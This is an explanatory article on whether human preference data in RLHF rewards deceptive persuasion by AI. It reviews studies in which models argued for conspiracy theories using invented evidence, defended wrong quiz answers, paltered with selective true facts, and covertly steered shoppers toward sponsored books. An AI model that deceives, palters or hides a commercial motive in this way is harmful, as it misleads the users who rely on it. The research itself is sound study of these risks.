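# How human raters judge deceptive and honest persuasion by AI, and whether preference data rewards deception

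## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgements of which answer is better. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of the method in 2022. Human comparisons still go into the newest models. Anthropic states that it pays workers for "preference selection" in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document published alongside the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of the next card.

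People comparing two answers may prefer one because it is better or because it is more persuasive. If they pick a persuasive answer that misleads them over an honest one, training can teach the assistant to mislead. This requires three things, each of which can hold without the others: deceptive answers have to persuade people, people have to judge them better than honest ones, and those judgements have to reach the training data.

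### Two replies about a laptop

In a hypothetical case, a shopper who travels for work asks a store's AI assistant whether a certain laptop would suit long days away from a desk. The laptop has a good screen and keyboard, but its battery lasts about four hours. A candid reply praises the screen and keyboard, then gives the battery life and suggests carrying the charger or looking at another model. A silent reply calls the laptop a great choice for travel and praises the screen, keyboard and low weight, but doesn't mention the battery.

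Both replies are persuasion, an attempt to change what someone believes, chooses or buys. The candid reply is honest persuasion because its claims are accurate and it leaves out nothing that would change the shopper's conclusion. Deceptive persuasion creates a false impression through false claims, omission or one-sided presentation. The silent reply does this by omission: every factual detail in it is accurate, but a shopper who asked about long days will infer that the battery can cope with them. A false claim would be that the battery lasts eleven hours. A one-sided presentation might quote the manufacturer's "up to eleven hours", which is true at minimum brightness with the wireless off, and then move on to the screen. Philosophers call a true statement that deliberately implies a falsehood a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008)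 gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was true in the present tense but implied that there had never been one.

Omission is the form philosophers argue about most. Some count it as deception whenever one person keeps another from learning a truth. Others reply that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a philosopher who counts withholding as deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion. By that standard the silent reply is deceptive, because of what the shopper asked. If the shopper had asked only which laptop had the best screen, silence about the battery might have left them uninformed but not misled. Such an answer falls short of honest persuasion but isn't clearly deceptive.

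The assistant could also give the shopper the same false belief by mistake, if it says eleven hours because it learned the figure from a faulty specification sheet. On the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false, so a mistaken assistant deceives nobody. Other philosophers allow that people can deceive by mistake. An intermediate definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Thomas Carson, requires only that the speaker intentionally causes a false belief without believing it to be true. On this definition, someone who has no view on whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a friend that it is, deceives the friend if the bridge is dangerous.

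Intention is hard to apply to a language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Measuring honesty would mean comparing what the model writes with what it believes, and they had no way to infer its beliefs. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether its statements about the world were true. A workable way to distinguish deception from error is to look at the source of the false impression. An ordinary error comes from bad information or faulty reasoning, so there is no particular reason for it to help the sale, whereas deceptive persuasion tends to favour the sale. But a single answer can't show this tendency, and some errors also favour the sale. For example, a model that learned battery figures from manufacturers' advertising would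 overstate them by mistake.

This makes it hard for a rater who sees only the text to detect deception. To catch a false claim, the rater needs a fact from outside the text. To catch an omission, the rater first has to think of the question the reply left out, which is difficult because the reply reads as complete. To tell deception from error, the rater also needs to know how the model came to write the sentence, and looking up the battery life would not show that.

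In practice, annotators often do not look things up. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were helpful and honest. The researchers expected little fact-checking and saw little. For example, workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

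### From a choice to a trained model

Before raters compare any answers, a developer usually fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. The process then runs as follows.

1. Someone supplies a prompt. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier models and had contractors write others. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages, in open-ended conversations.
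2. The model generates candidate outputs. Anthropic's workers saw two at a time, OpenAI's contractors between four and nine.
3. A rater chooses. At Anthropic the conversation then continued from the chosen reply. OpenAI's contractors ranked the whole set, and a ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs.
4. The developer trains a reward model on those pairs. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, and training adjusts it until the chosen output in each pair tends to get the higher number.
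5. The developer optimises the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's version includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler option is best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score; Anthropic mostly used an N of 16 when it collected data this way.

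OpenAI ran the last step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model in place of human raters. A contractor's choice between the candid and the silent reply affects this step only by slightly adjusting the reward model, which then scores answers about phones, mortgages and medicines.

A good deal of information is lost between the third step and the fourth. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so "slightly better" and "far better" counted the same. The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The judgements may also come from only a few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and at an early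 stage of Anthropic's project roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual reason for training on comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. This is plausible for a poem or an explanation, but much less so for the silent reply, because raters can't see the flaw unless they already know about the battery.

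Pairs also no longer come only from human choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, note that developers had begun to use AI models' judgements alongside those of crowdworkers. The reward model in *RightDiff* (2026) draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs from public collections. One of these collections, HelpSteer3, contains professional annotators' choices with written reasons. Another pairs working programs with copies that its makers deliberately broke by adding bugs, so nobody has to judge which is better. According to Lambert, it is not known how leading developers mix human and AI judgements, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Human preference probably matters most where no automatic check exists, which includes much of sales and advice.

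### What the reward number means

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. If outputs A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp is the exponential function. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))). Only the gap between the two rewards matters, and adding 10 to both would change nothing. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so raters should choose A 73% of the time. To go the other way, take the natural logarithm of the odds. A choice rate of 55% means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2.

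| Reward gap (rA − rB) | Rate at which raters choose A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that reply scored 1 higher than the other, 0.69 if the two scored the same, and 1.31 if it scored 1 lower. If raters prefer silent replies to candid ones in 55% of otherwise similar pairs, the total penalty is lowest when the silent reply scores 0.2 higher. Training can amplify even a preference this small.

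Different groups of raters can produce the same 55%. Every rater might lean slightly towards the silent reply, or nine in ten might have no preference and pick at random while the tenth falls for the sales talk every time. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases. In *Lecture 2* of a course that goes with the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

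The scores can still approximate raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two replies' scores predicted how often workers chose the higher-scoring one. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions matched workers' choices very closely. They took this as grounds for trusting the scores within the range they had tested. But the scores predict how likely a rater is to choose an answer, and they reflect whether the answer is true only to the extent that raters notice and care.

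Anthropic's researchers tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where it picked the better answer 86% of the time. It made three mistakes with notably high confidence, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst, the question was how US presidential elections work. One answer was an apology and a suggestion to try Google. The other explained the Electoral College at length, cited a government website, and gave the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and 270 is the number needed to win. The reward model strongly favoured the second. This is limited evidence about human raters, because the researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves and the reward model had been trained only on text by AI models. The honest answer was also close to useless, so a rater who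 chose the long one might simply have wanted an answer.

That last difficulty is general, because one number has to represent everything a rater liked or disliked. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists honesty alongside helpfulness, tone, format and length among the things a reward model compresses into a single score. Suppose, for simplicity, that these add up. If the silent reply gains 0.5 for its warmth and loses 0.3 for saying nothing about the battery, it comes out 0.2 ahead, even though the raters valued candour. A win for a deceptive answer is therefore not by itself evidence that people like deception. *CSPF* (2026) also points out that a model can improve on overall preference while getting worse on one of the qualities that make it up. Honesty could be that quality.

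### Persuading, rating and choosing

Researchers who study how people respond to persuasion measure at least three things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The most direct measure of persuasion is a change in belief or behaviour. A researcher could ask shoppers how long they think a laptop's battery lasts before and after they read an AI's reply about it, or count how many buy the laptop, and compare the results with those of people who read something else. A rating is a score for a single output. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors score overall quality from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for faults such as made-up information or harmful advice. A pairwise choice records only which of two outputs a rater preferred.

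These can easily differ. A shopper might believe the silent reply and buy the laptop, yet give the reply a 4 for sounding pushy. Another might give the candid reply a 7 and buy nothing. Pairwise comparisons should expose omissions better than single ratings do, because a rater who sees only the silent reply has no cue that anything is missing, while one who sees both replies can read the battery life in the candid one. Comparisons help less against false claims, since a rater who reads "four hours" in one reply and "eleven hours" in the other still has to guess which is true. They don't help when both replies are silent, which may well be common when both come from the same model, because one silent reply wins either way. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong.

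Developers usually train on pairwise choices and tend to set ratings aside, although UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset, turned ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated output with a lower-rated one. Hardly any of this data records what the rater came to believe. A purchase is harder to classify, because it is a change in behaviour that can also serve as feedback. If a company trains its assistant on sales, it directly rewards whatever persuades people to buy, without anyone having judged the answer to be good.

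### Whose judgement it is

Annotator feedback comes from people hired to compare or score outputs, usually responses to someone else's request. User feedback comes from people using a product, and includes thumbs-up ratings, votes between two answers, and purchases. Some companies use user feedback only to compare models, not to train them.

OpenAI's contractors were purely annotators. They read prompts that customers had written and tried to work out what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could get this wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers were also paid annotators, but they judged replies to their own messages, as users do. It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, with inspiring the question. The concern is sycophancy, which means agreeing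 with or flattering the user when the facts call for correction. People who judge answers to their own questions have opinions that the model can agree with.

A related distinction is between the person being persuaded and an onlooker. The shopper who receives the silent reply is being persuaded. A contractor who reads the exchange afterwards is an onlooker, with no trip coming up and no money at stake. A paid crowdworker who asks for laptop advice as part of the job is also being persuaded, but will not be buying the laptop. Participants in experiments can be in either position, and a finding about onlookers may not hold for buyers.

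It is unclear whether the onlooker or the shopper is the better judge. The onlooker has less reason to enjoy flattery and can follow written instructions to check claims, but has to guess how long the shopper needs the battery to last each day. The shopper knows this and has good reason to care about the battery, but usually gives feedback too early. A shopper who gives a thumbs-up on the day of the sale has not yet used the battery on a long train journey.

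## Direct comparisons of deceptive and honest persuasion

In several experiments, an AI model tries to persuade people of something true or false, and they report what they believe or what they think of the model, usually before anyone tells them whether it misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both beliefs and ratings of the model in four studies with 3,996 American adults.

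### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. In both cases, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case possible, inventing evidence if necessary. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory usually meant arguing for something false.

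In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost none of its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. The 1.5-point gap between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so on average the model misled people about as well as it corrected them. Changes of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against their theory (16%) than among those who heard the case for it (7%).

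Participants also rated the model straight after the conversation.

| Rating | Model arguing for the theory | Model arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Information they had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Bias (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in generative AI (7-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

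Raters scored the misleading model higher on argument strength, new information and collaboration. The difference in trust was much smaller but still statistically significant, and there was no detectable difference in perceived bias.

The gap in argument strength is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of the misleading model would be higher than a random rating of the debunking model about 59% of the time. If raters chose one answer over another at that rate, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a reward gap of slightly under 0.4. This is only an analogy, because each participant talked with one model and nobody chose between the two.

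Participants who found the two models equally biased were arguably right, because both had instructions to argue one side. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence that people can't tell when a model is misleading them. The study didn't ask whether the model seemed honest.

The timing of the ratings matters more, because participants gave them before a debriefing in which a second model rebutted the first one's false claims. The debriefing cut belief among misled participants by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Their opinion of the first model might have fallen too, but the ratings came too early to show it. Annotators who don't check claims are in the same position as these participants before the debriefing.

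The debunking model could also invent evidence, and 11.8% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 26.5% for the model arguing for the false conclusion. The study therefore compares arguing for a true conclusion with arguing for a false one, rather than honest persuasion with deceptive persuasion.

A second study, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards in place and found nearly the same results. The model complied with almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The misleading model again got better ratings for argument strength, new information and collaboration.

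One sentence late in the paper probably has the two conditions the wrong way round. It states that ratings and trust across all four studies were higher in the debunking condition, but the abstract and the discussion both state the opposite. The results of the first two studies, which supplied nearly half of the participants, also favoured the misleading model. The last two studies would have to reverse that pattern strongly for the sentence to be right, and the main text describes no such reversal.

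### When the model has to tell the truth

In a third study of 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of those arguments fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking still moved people by 11.0 points.

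Part of the drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the unconstrained model's.

What remained was mostly paltering, in which the model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 5.1 points in this study, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two earlier ones. This is still deceptive persuasion by the definition used here, because a one-sided selection of true statements creates a false impression. A rater who checked every claim would find little to object to, just as a rater who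 checked the laptop's weight and screen would find nothing wrong with the silent reply.

The fourth study randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote | Fall in belief when told to debunk | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
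| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Among the three models that followed the instruction, the one with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger share of false claims didn't obviously make a model more persuasive.

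This study also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. People seem to be more careful about what they would repeat in public than about what they come to believe. The posts were hypothetical, so this is evidence only about intentions, but it suggests that a rater who is accountable for a judgement may be harder to fool than one who only reports an impression.

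### Siding with the listener

Costello and colleagues suggest that the ratings could be explained without assuming that participants liked deception. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the model that argued for the theory affirmed their judgement, while the one that argued against it challenged them. This could easily explain why the misleading model seemed more collaborative, and perhaps why its arguments seemed stronger. Novelty may account for the rating on new information, since most people already know the official account of the moon landings and fewer have heard the supposed evidence against it.

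It is unclear how much of the difference this explains. Average belief started at 55, only slightly on the theory's side, so the debunking model was not contradicting committed believers. Some participants started below 50, meaning they leaned against their theory. If agreement drives the ratings, the misleading model's lead should shrink or reverse among them. Comparing their ratings with those of participants who started above 50 would help test this.

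A reward model would learn the same preference for deceptive answers whatever its cause, but the cause affects where those answers would win. If raters reward agreement, deception would be a form of sycophancy and would help only where the truth is unwelcome, since a truthful answer that agrees with the rater does just as well. If raters are instead impressed by evidence that a truthful model can't supply, deceptive answers could win even on subjects where the rater has no opinion, such as the battery life of an unfamiliar laptop.

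### Questions with right answers

Quiz questions make it easier to separate truth from agreement because researchers can choose in advance which answer the model defends. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer by a label that quiz takers couldn't see. Quiz takers knew the advice might not be helpful.

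Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. These rates don't account for how often people would have been right without Claude. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so deception changed accuracy slightly more than honest persuasion did, by 15.1 points compared with 12.2.

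That comparison is also unfair, because accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Without help, about 30% of answers would have been wrong. A gain of 12.2 points means that truthful arguments corrected about 41% of those. Deceptive arguments changed about 22% of the answers that would have been right to wrong ones. A follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 gives similar figures, 34% and 23%. So truthful arguments did have some advantage, although people who are wrong may just be easier to persuade, since they are probably less sure of their answers.

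People seemed to notice when Claude was wrong. Their compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their compliance with its right answers barely changed. Quiz takers had money at stake, which gave them a reason to be careful. However, the study measured only persuasion, not what people thought of Claude.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence and controlled for how often the AI agreed with participants. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and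 always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers chose these questions so that both advisers agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, which meant the wrong adviser couldn't win people over by agreeing with them more often. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had been right. In one experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. Advisers that had been wrong on the first four questions changed the participant's answer to the fifth 89% of the time, compared with 90% for advisers that had been right on all four. Whether the adviser argued for the correct answer on the fifth question also made no detectable difference.

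The advantage a model gained from arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and didn't change it. Since people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, truth probably has little advantage in most cases.

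Some of the overall advantage came from models openly abandoning their position, which they did in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Without those conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence became stronger.

The ratings are more encouraging, because in the third experiment people who never learned the right answers still rated the adviser that was always wrong as less persuasive and more deceptive than the one that was always right. But they followed it at least as often. On the final question, where both advisers argued for a wrong answer, the adviser that had always been wrong changed 48% of participants' answers and the one that had been right until then changed 38%, a difference that may be due to chance. In the first experiment,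 where participants learned the answers, they rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then followed it 61% of the time. A model can evidently persuade people who rate it poorly, so training on their ratings would favour honesty more than training on their behaviour.

This conflicts with the ratings of the conspiracy models. The simplest explanation is that agreement was balanced in one study and not in the other, but the studies also differed in their topics, models and participants. The quiz results aren't entirely consistent either. In the second experiment, people without feedback saw the two advisers as about equally deceptive, and in the third they found them about equally likeable and reliable. Participants were also unusually well placed to notice errors, because the first four questions were ones they had answered with about 90% confidence on average.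 Someone asking about an unfamiliar laptop has much less knowledge to check the advice against.

Participants were poor at telling deception from error. After learning that an adviser had been wrong every time, they rated it about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7 on average) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). The adviser had in fact been told to mislead them. Even researchers found some forms of deception hard to identify. When two of them independently labelled transcripts, they agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading.

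### Two earlier studies

Two studies from 2024 are often cited as evidence that deception is more persuasive than honesty. Both used models that are long out of date, and both measured changes in belief or opinion.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. For some people, the verdict came with an explanation written by GPT-3, which was honest for about half of the statements and deceptive for the rest. The two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. For news headlines, deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones when the headline was true and 0.29 points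 further when it was false.

Those figures measure the size of the change in belief in either direction, so they depend on how far people could move. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has much less room to move when an honest explanation confirms that belief than when a deceptive one contradicts it. If participants' initial beliefs mostly leaned the right way, deceptive explanations would look more powerful even if both kinds were equally convincing. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Their finding that an explanation strengthens a deceptive verdict is more secure, since it compares deceptive verdicts with and without explanations. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

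An example in the paper also shows how easily researchers can mislabel deception. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This error wouldn't affect the main results, which concern news headlines. Participants said how much they trusted the AI only at the end, after seeing both honest and deceptive feedback, so their answers can't show which they preferred.

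In a 2024 study of persuasiveness involving 3,832 people, Anthropic had its models write arguments of about 250 words for opinions on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. One prompt let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. The other three asked for a compelling case, expert rhetoric or logical reasoning. Readers rated their support for the opinion from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The prompt that allowed fabrication produced the largest shifts in support overall.

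This design avoids the problem of agreement because every argument for a given opinion supported the same conclusion at about the same length, and only the means of persuasion varied. But the prompts also asked for different styles of writing. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, persuaded readers more than emotional and rhetorical language, so the deceptive prompt may have done well partly because it encouraged the model to cite statistics. The effects were also small, with most readers either keeping their answer or moving up by a single point.

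### What a fair test would hold constant

| Study | Evidence of persuasion | Ratings of the AI or its arguments | Choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief, intention to share | Argument strength, new information, collaboration, bias, trust | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Quiz answers | None reported | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Quiz answers, confidence | Persuasiveness, likeability, reliability, errors, deceptiveness | No |
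| Danry and colleagues | Belief | Trust, but not separately for honest and deceptive feedback | No |
| Anthropic | Support for an opinion | None reported | No |

None of the five studies recorded which of two answers people preferred, which is the judgement that developers usually train on. A study that did so would also have to make sure that honest and deceptive answers differed in as little else as possible:

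- Both kinds of answer should agree with the rater equally often. Researchers can balance agreement across questions, or have both answers support the same conclusion, one with accurate evidence and the other with invented or selective evidence.
- The answers should be about the same length. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the number of checkable claims a model makes predicts how persuasive it is, and longer answers have room for more of them.
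- The models should try equally hard. A prompt that tells a model to deceive will often also tell it to be as convincing as possible, and a model told only to be honest may not bother. The Institute found that asking a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Extra effort may also bring more confident wording, which can sway raters whether or not it is deceptive.
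- Honest and deceptive answers should deal with the same topics, and raters should know equally little or equally much about them, because confident people are harder to mislead.
- Raters should have the same stake in the outcome. Someone paid for correct answers has a reason to be careful that an annotator paid by the hour lacks, and a buyer spending their own money may behave differently from both.

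Researchers would also need to confirm that the deceptive answers are in fact deceptive. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 mostly produced arguments against the theory. Counting those answers as deceptive could make it seem that raters liked deception when they actually liked a refusal to deceive.

A test that matches deceptive and honest answers on agreement, confidence and length could find no preference for deception even if deceptive answers usually win in practice. Deceptive answers may win approval mainly through agreement and confidence, and honest answers may need extra words for caveats. Matched answers are right for testing whether people like deception itself, but to predict what training will reward, researchers also need to compare answers as models would naturally write them.

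### A proposed blind test

An independent researcher seeking funding on the site Manifund has proposed measuring raters' choices directly. The researcher plans to give 1,000 prompts to eight leading models under four conditions: a deceptive system prompt, an honest one, a neutral one, and an honest one that asks for high effort. Workers recruited online would then complete 2,700 rankings of the 32,000 responses without knowing how they were produced, and AI judges would also rate the responses. The researcher promises to register the design before collecting data and to publish the results whatever they are. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public.

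The high-effort honest condition is the best feature of the design. Deceptive answers may beat neutral ones because the model tried harder, but that explanation is less likely if they also beat high-effort honest answers.

According to the proposal, 2,700 rankings are enough to detect a shift of 2.1 percentage points from chance with 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real shift of that size four times out of five. The arithmetic holds if each ranking covers one answer from each condition and the test counts how often the deceptive answer comes first. With no preference, that should happen 25% of the time. The standard error of the observed share is

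√(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,700) = 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points.

A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a result 1.645 standard errors above chance. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true share has to lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. The detectable shift is therefore

(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.83 = 2.1 percentage points.

The study could detect an effect if the deceptive answer came first 27.1% of the time. A two-sided test, which also checks whether people dislike deceptive answers, could detect a shift of about 2.3 percentage points.

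This would be a sensitive test. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to a choice among four answers. If three of them have equal rewards and the fourth comes first 27.1% of the time, the fourth has a reward about 0.1 higher and would win just under 53% of direct comparisons with any one of the others.

The calculation assumes that all 2,700 rankings are independent, which is unlikely, because each worker will probably do several and may have consistent tastes. If 100 workers each did 27 rankings, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between any one worker's rankings, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 26 × 0.05 = 2.3, and the detectable shift would rise to about 3.1 points. Results for individual models would be much less precise, because each model would get only about 340 rankings, enough to detect a shift of roughly 6 points.

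The main question also calls for a different test, which would count how often raters placed the deceptive answer above the high-effort honest answer. Beating 25% isn't enough, because the deceptive answer could come first 28% of the time and still lose to the high-effort honest answer at 36%. With the same 2,700 rankings, the new test could detect a shift of about 2.4 points from the 50% expected by chance.

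The proposal also overstates the evidence by treating a preference among these workers as proof that RLHF selects for deception. The workers resemble annotators, but a developer's instructions, its choice of answers to compare and any AI judgements it adds could strengthen or weaken the preference.

The study's full budget is $18,000, including $3,250 for human rankings. With only part of the money, the researcher would reduce or drop those rankings and rely on AI judges. AI judges would be a poor substitute, because when Anthropic used models to score persuasiveness in its 2024 study, the scores didn't correlate well with human judgements.

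Some training research assumes the preference that this experiment would measure. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) programmed simulated labellers to choose a lie over the truth about 73% of the time when a lie detector had not flagged the lie.

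## Judgements of AI that sells

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people often followed advisers they had rated badly. Studies of AI sellers can show whether people also buy from sellers they rate badly, but only two studies measured both purchases and ratings in people, and few of the sellers lied about a product.

### Hiding the motive and misdescribing the product

Suppose the laptop's manufacturer pays the store to promote it. The assistant conceals its intent if it gives the candid reply, including the four-hour battery life, but doesn't mention the payment. The shopper then has the facts about the laptop but may wrongly think the assistant picked it on merit. If the assistant discloses the payment but says the battery lasts eleven hours, it makes a false product claim, and the shopper understands the motive but is wrong about the product.

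A rater with a specification sheet can catch a false battery figure, but checking every fact about the laptop won't reveal a concealed payment. A "Sponsored" label can disclose the payment, though it won't correct the figure. Raters who follow instructions to check claims would therefore penalise false product claims but miss concealed intent.

Concealing intent is deceptive persuasion only if the shopper would have given the advice less weight had they known about the payment. Researchers can test this by disclosing the motive to some people and seeing whether they choose differently from those who weren't told.

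### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran such a test with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

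- In the search condition, sponsored books came first on each page of results, without a label.
- In the neutral chat, sponsored books came first among the chatbot's suggestions, but every book kept its original description.
- In the persuasion condition, the researchers told the model to steer people towards sponsored books and told participants nothing.
- In the labelled condition, the model had the same goal, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
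- In the concealed condition, the researchers told the model to persuade people subtly, so that they wouldn't notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Overall experience (1 to 5) | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 3.85 | 33.1% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.16 | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 | 37.6% |
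| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.03 | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.08 | 38.2% |

About 20% of people using the search page picked a sponsored book, which is the share expected if they had chosen at random. The share rose to 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade people. If 80% would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book, the chatbot redirected about half of them. The five models didn't differ detectably in how well they redirected people.

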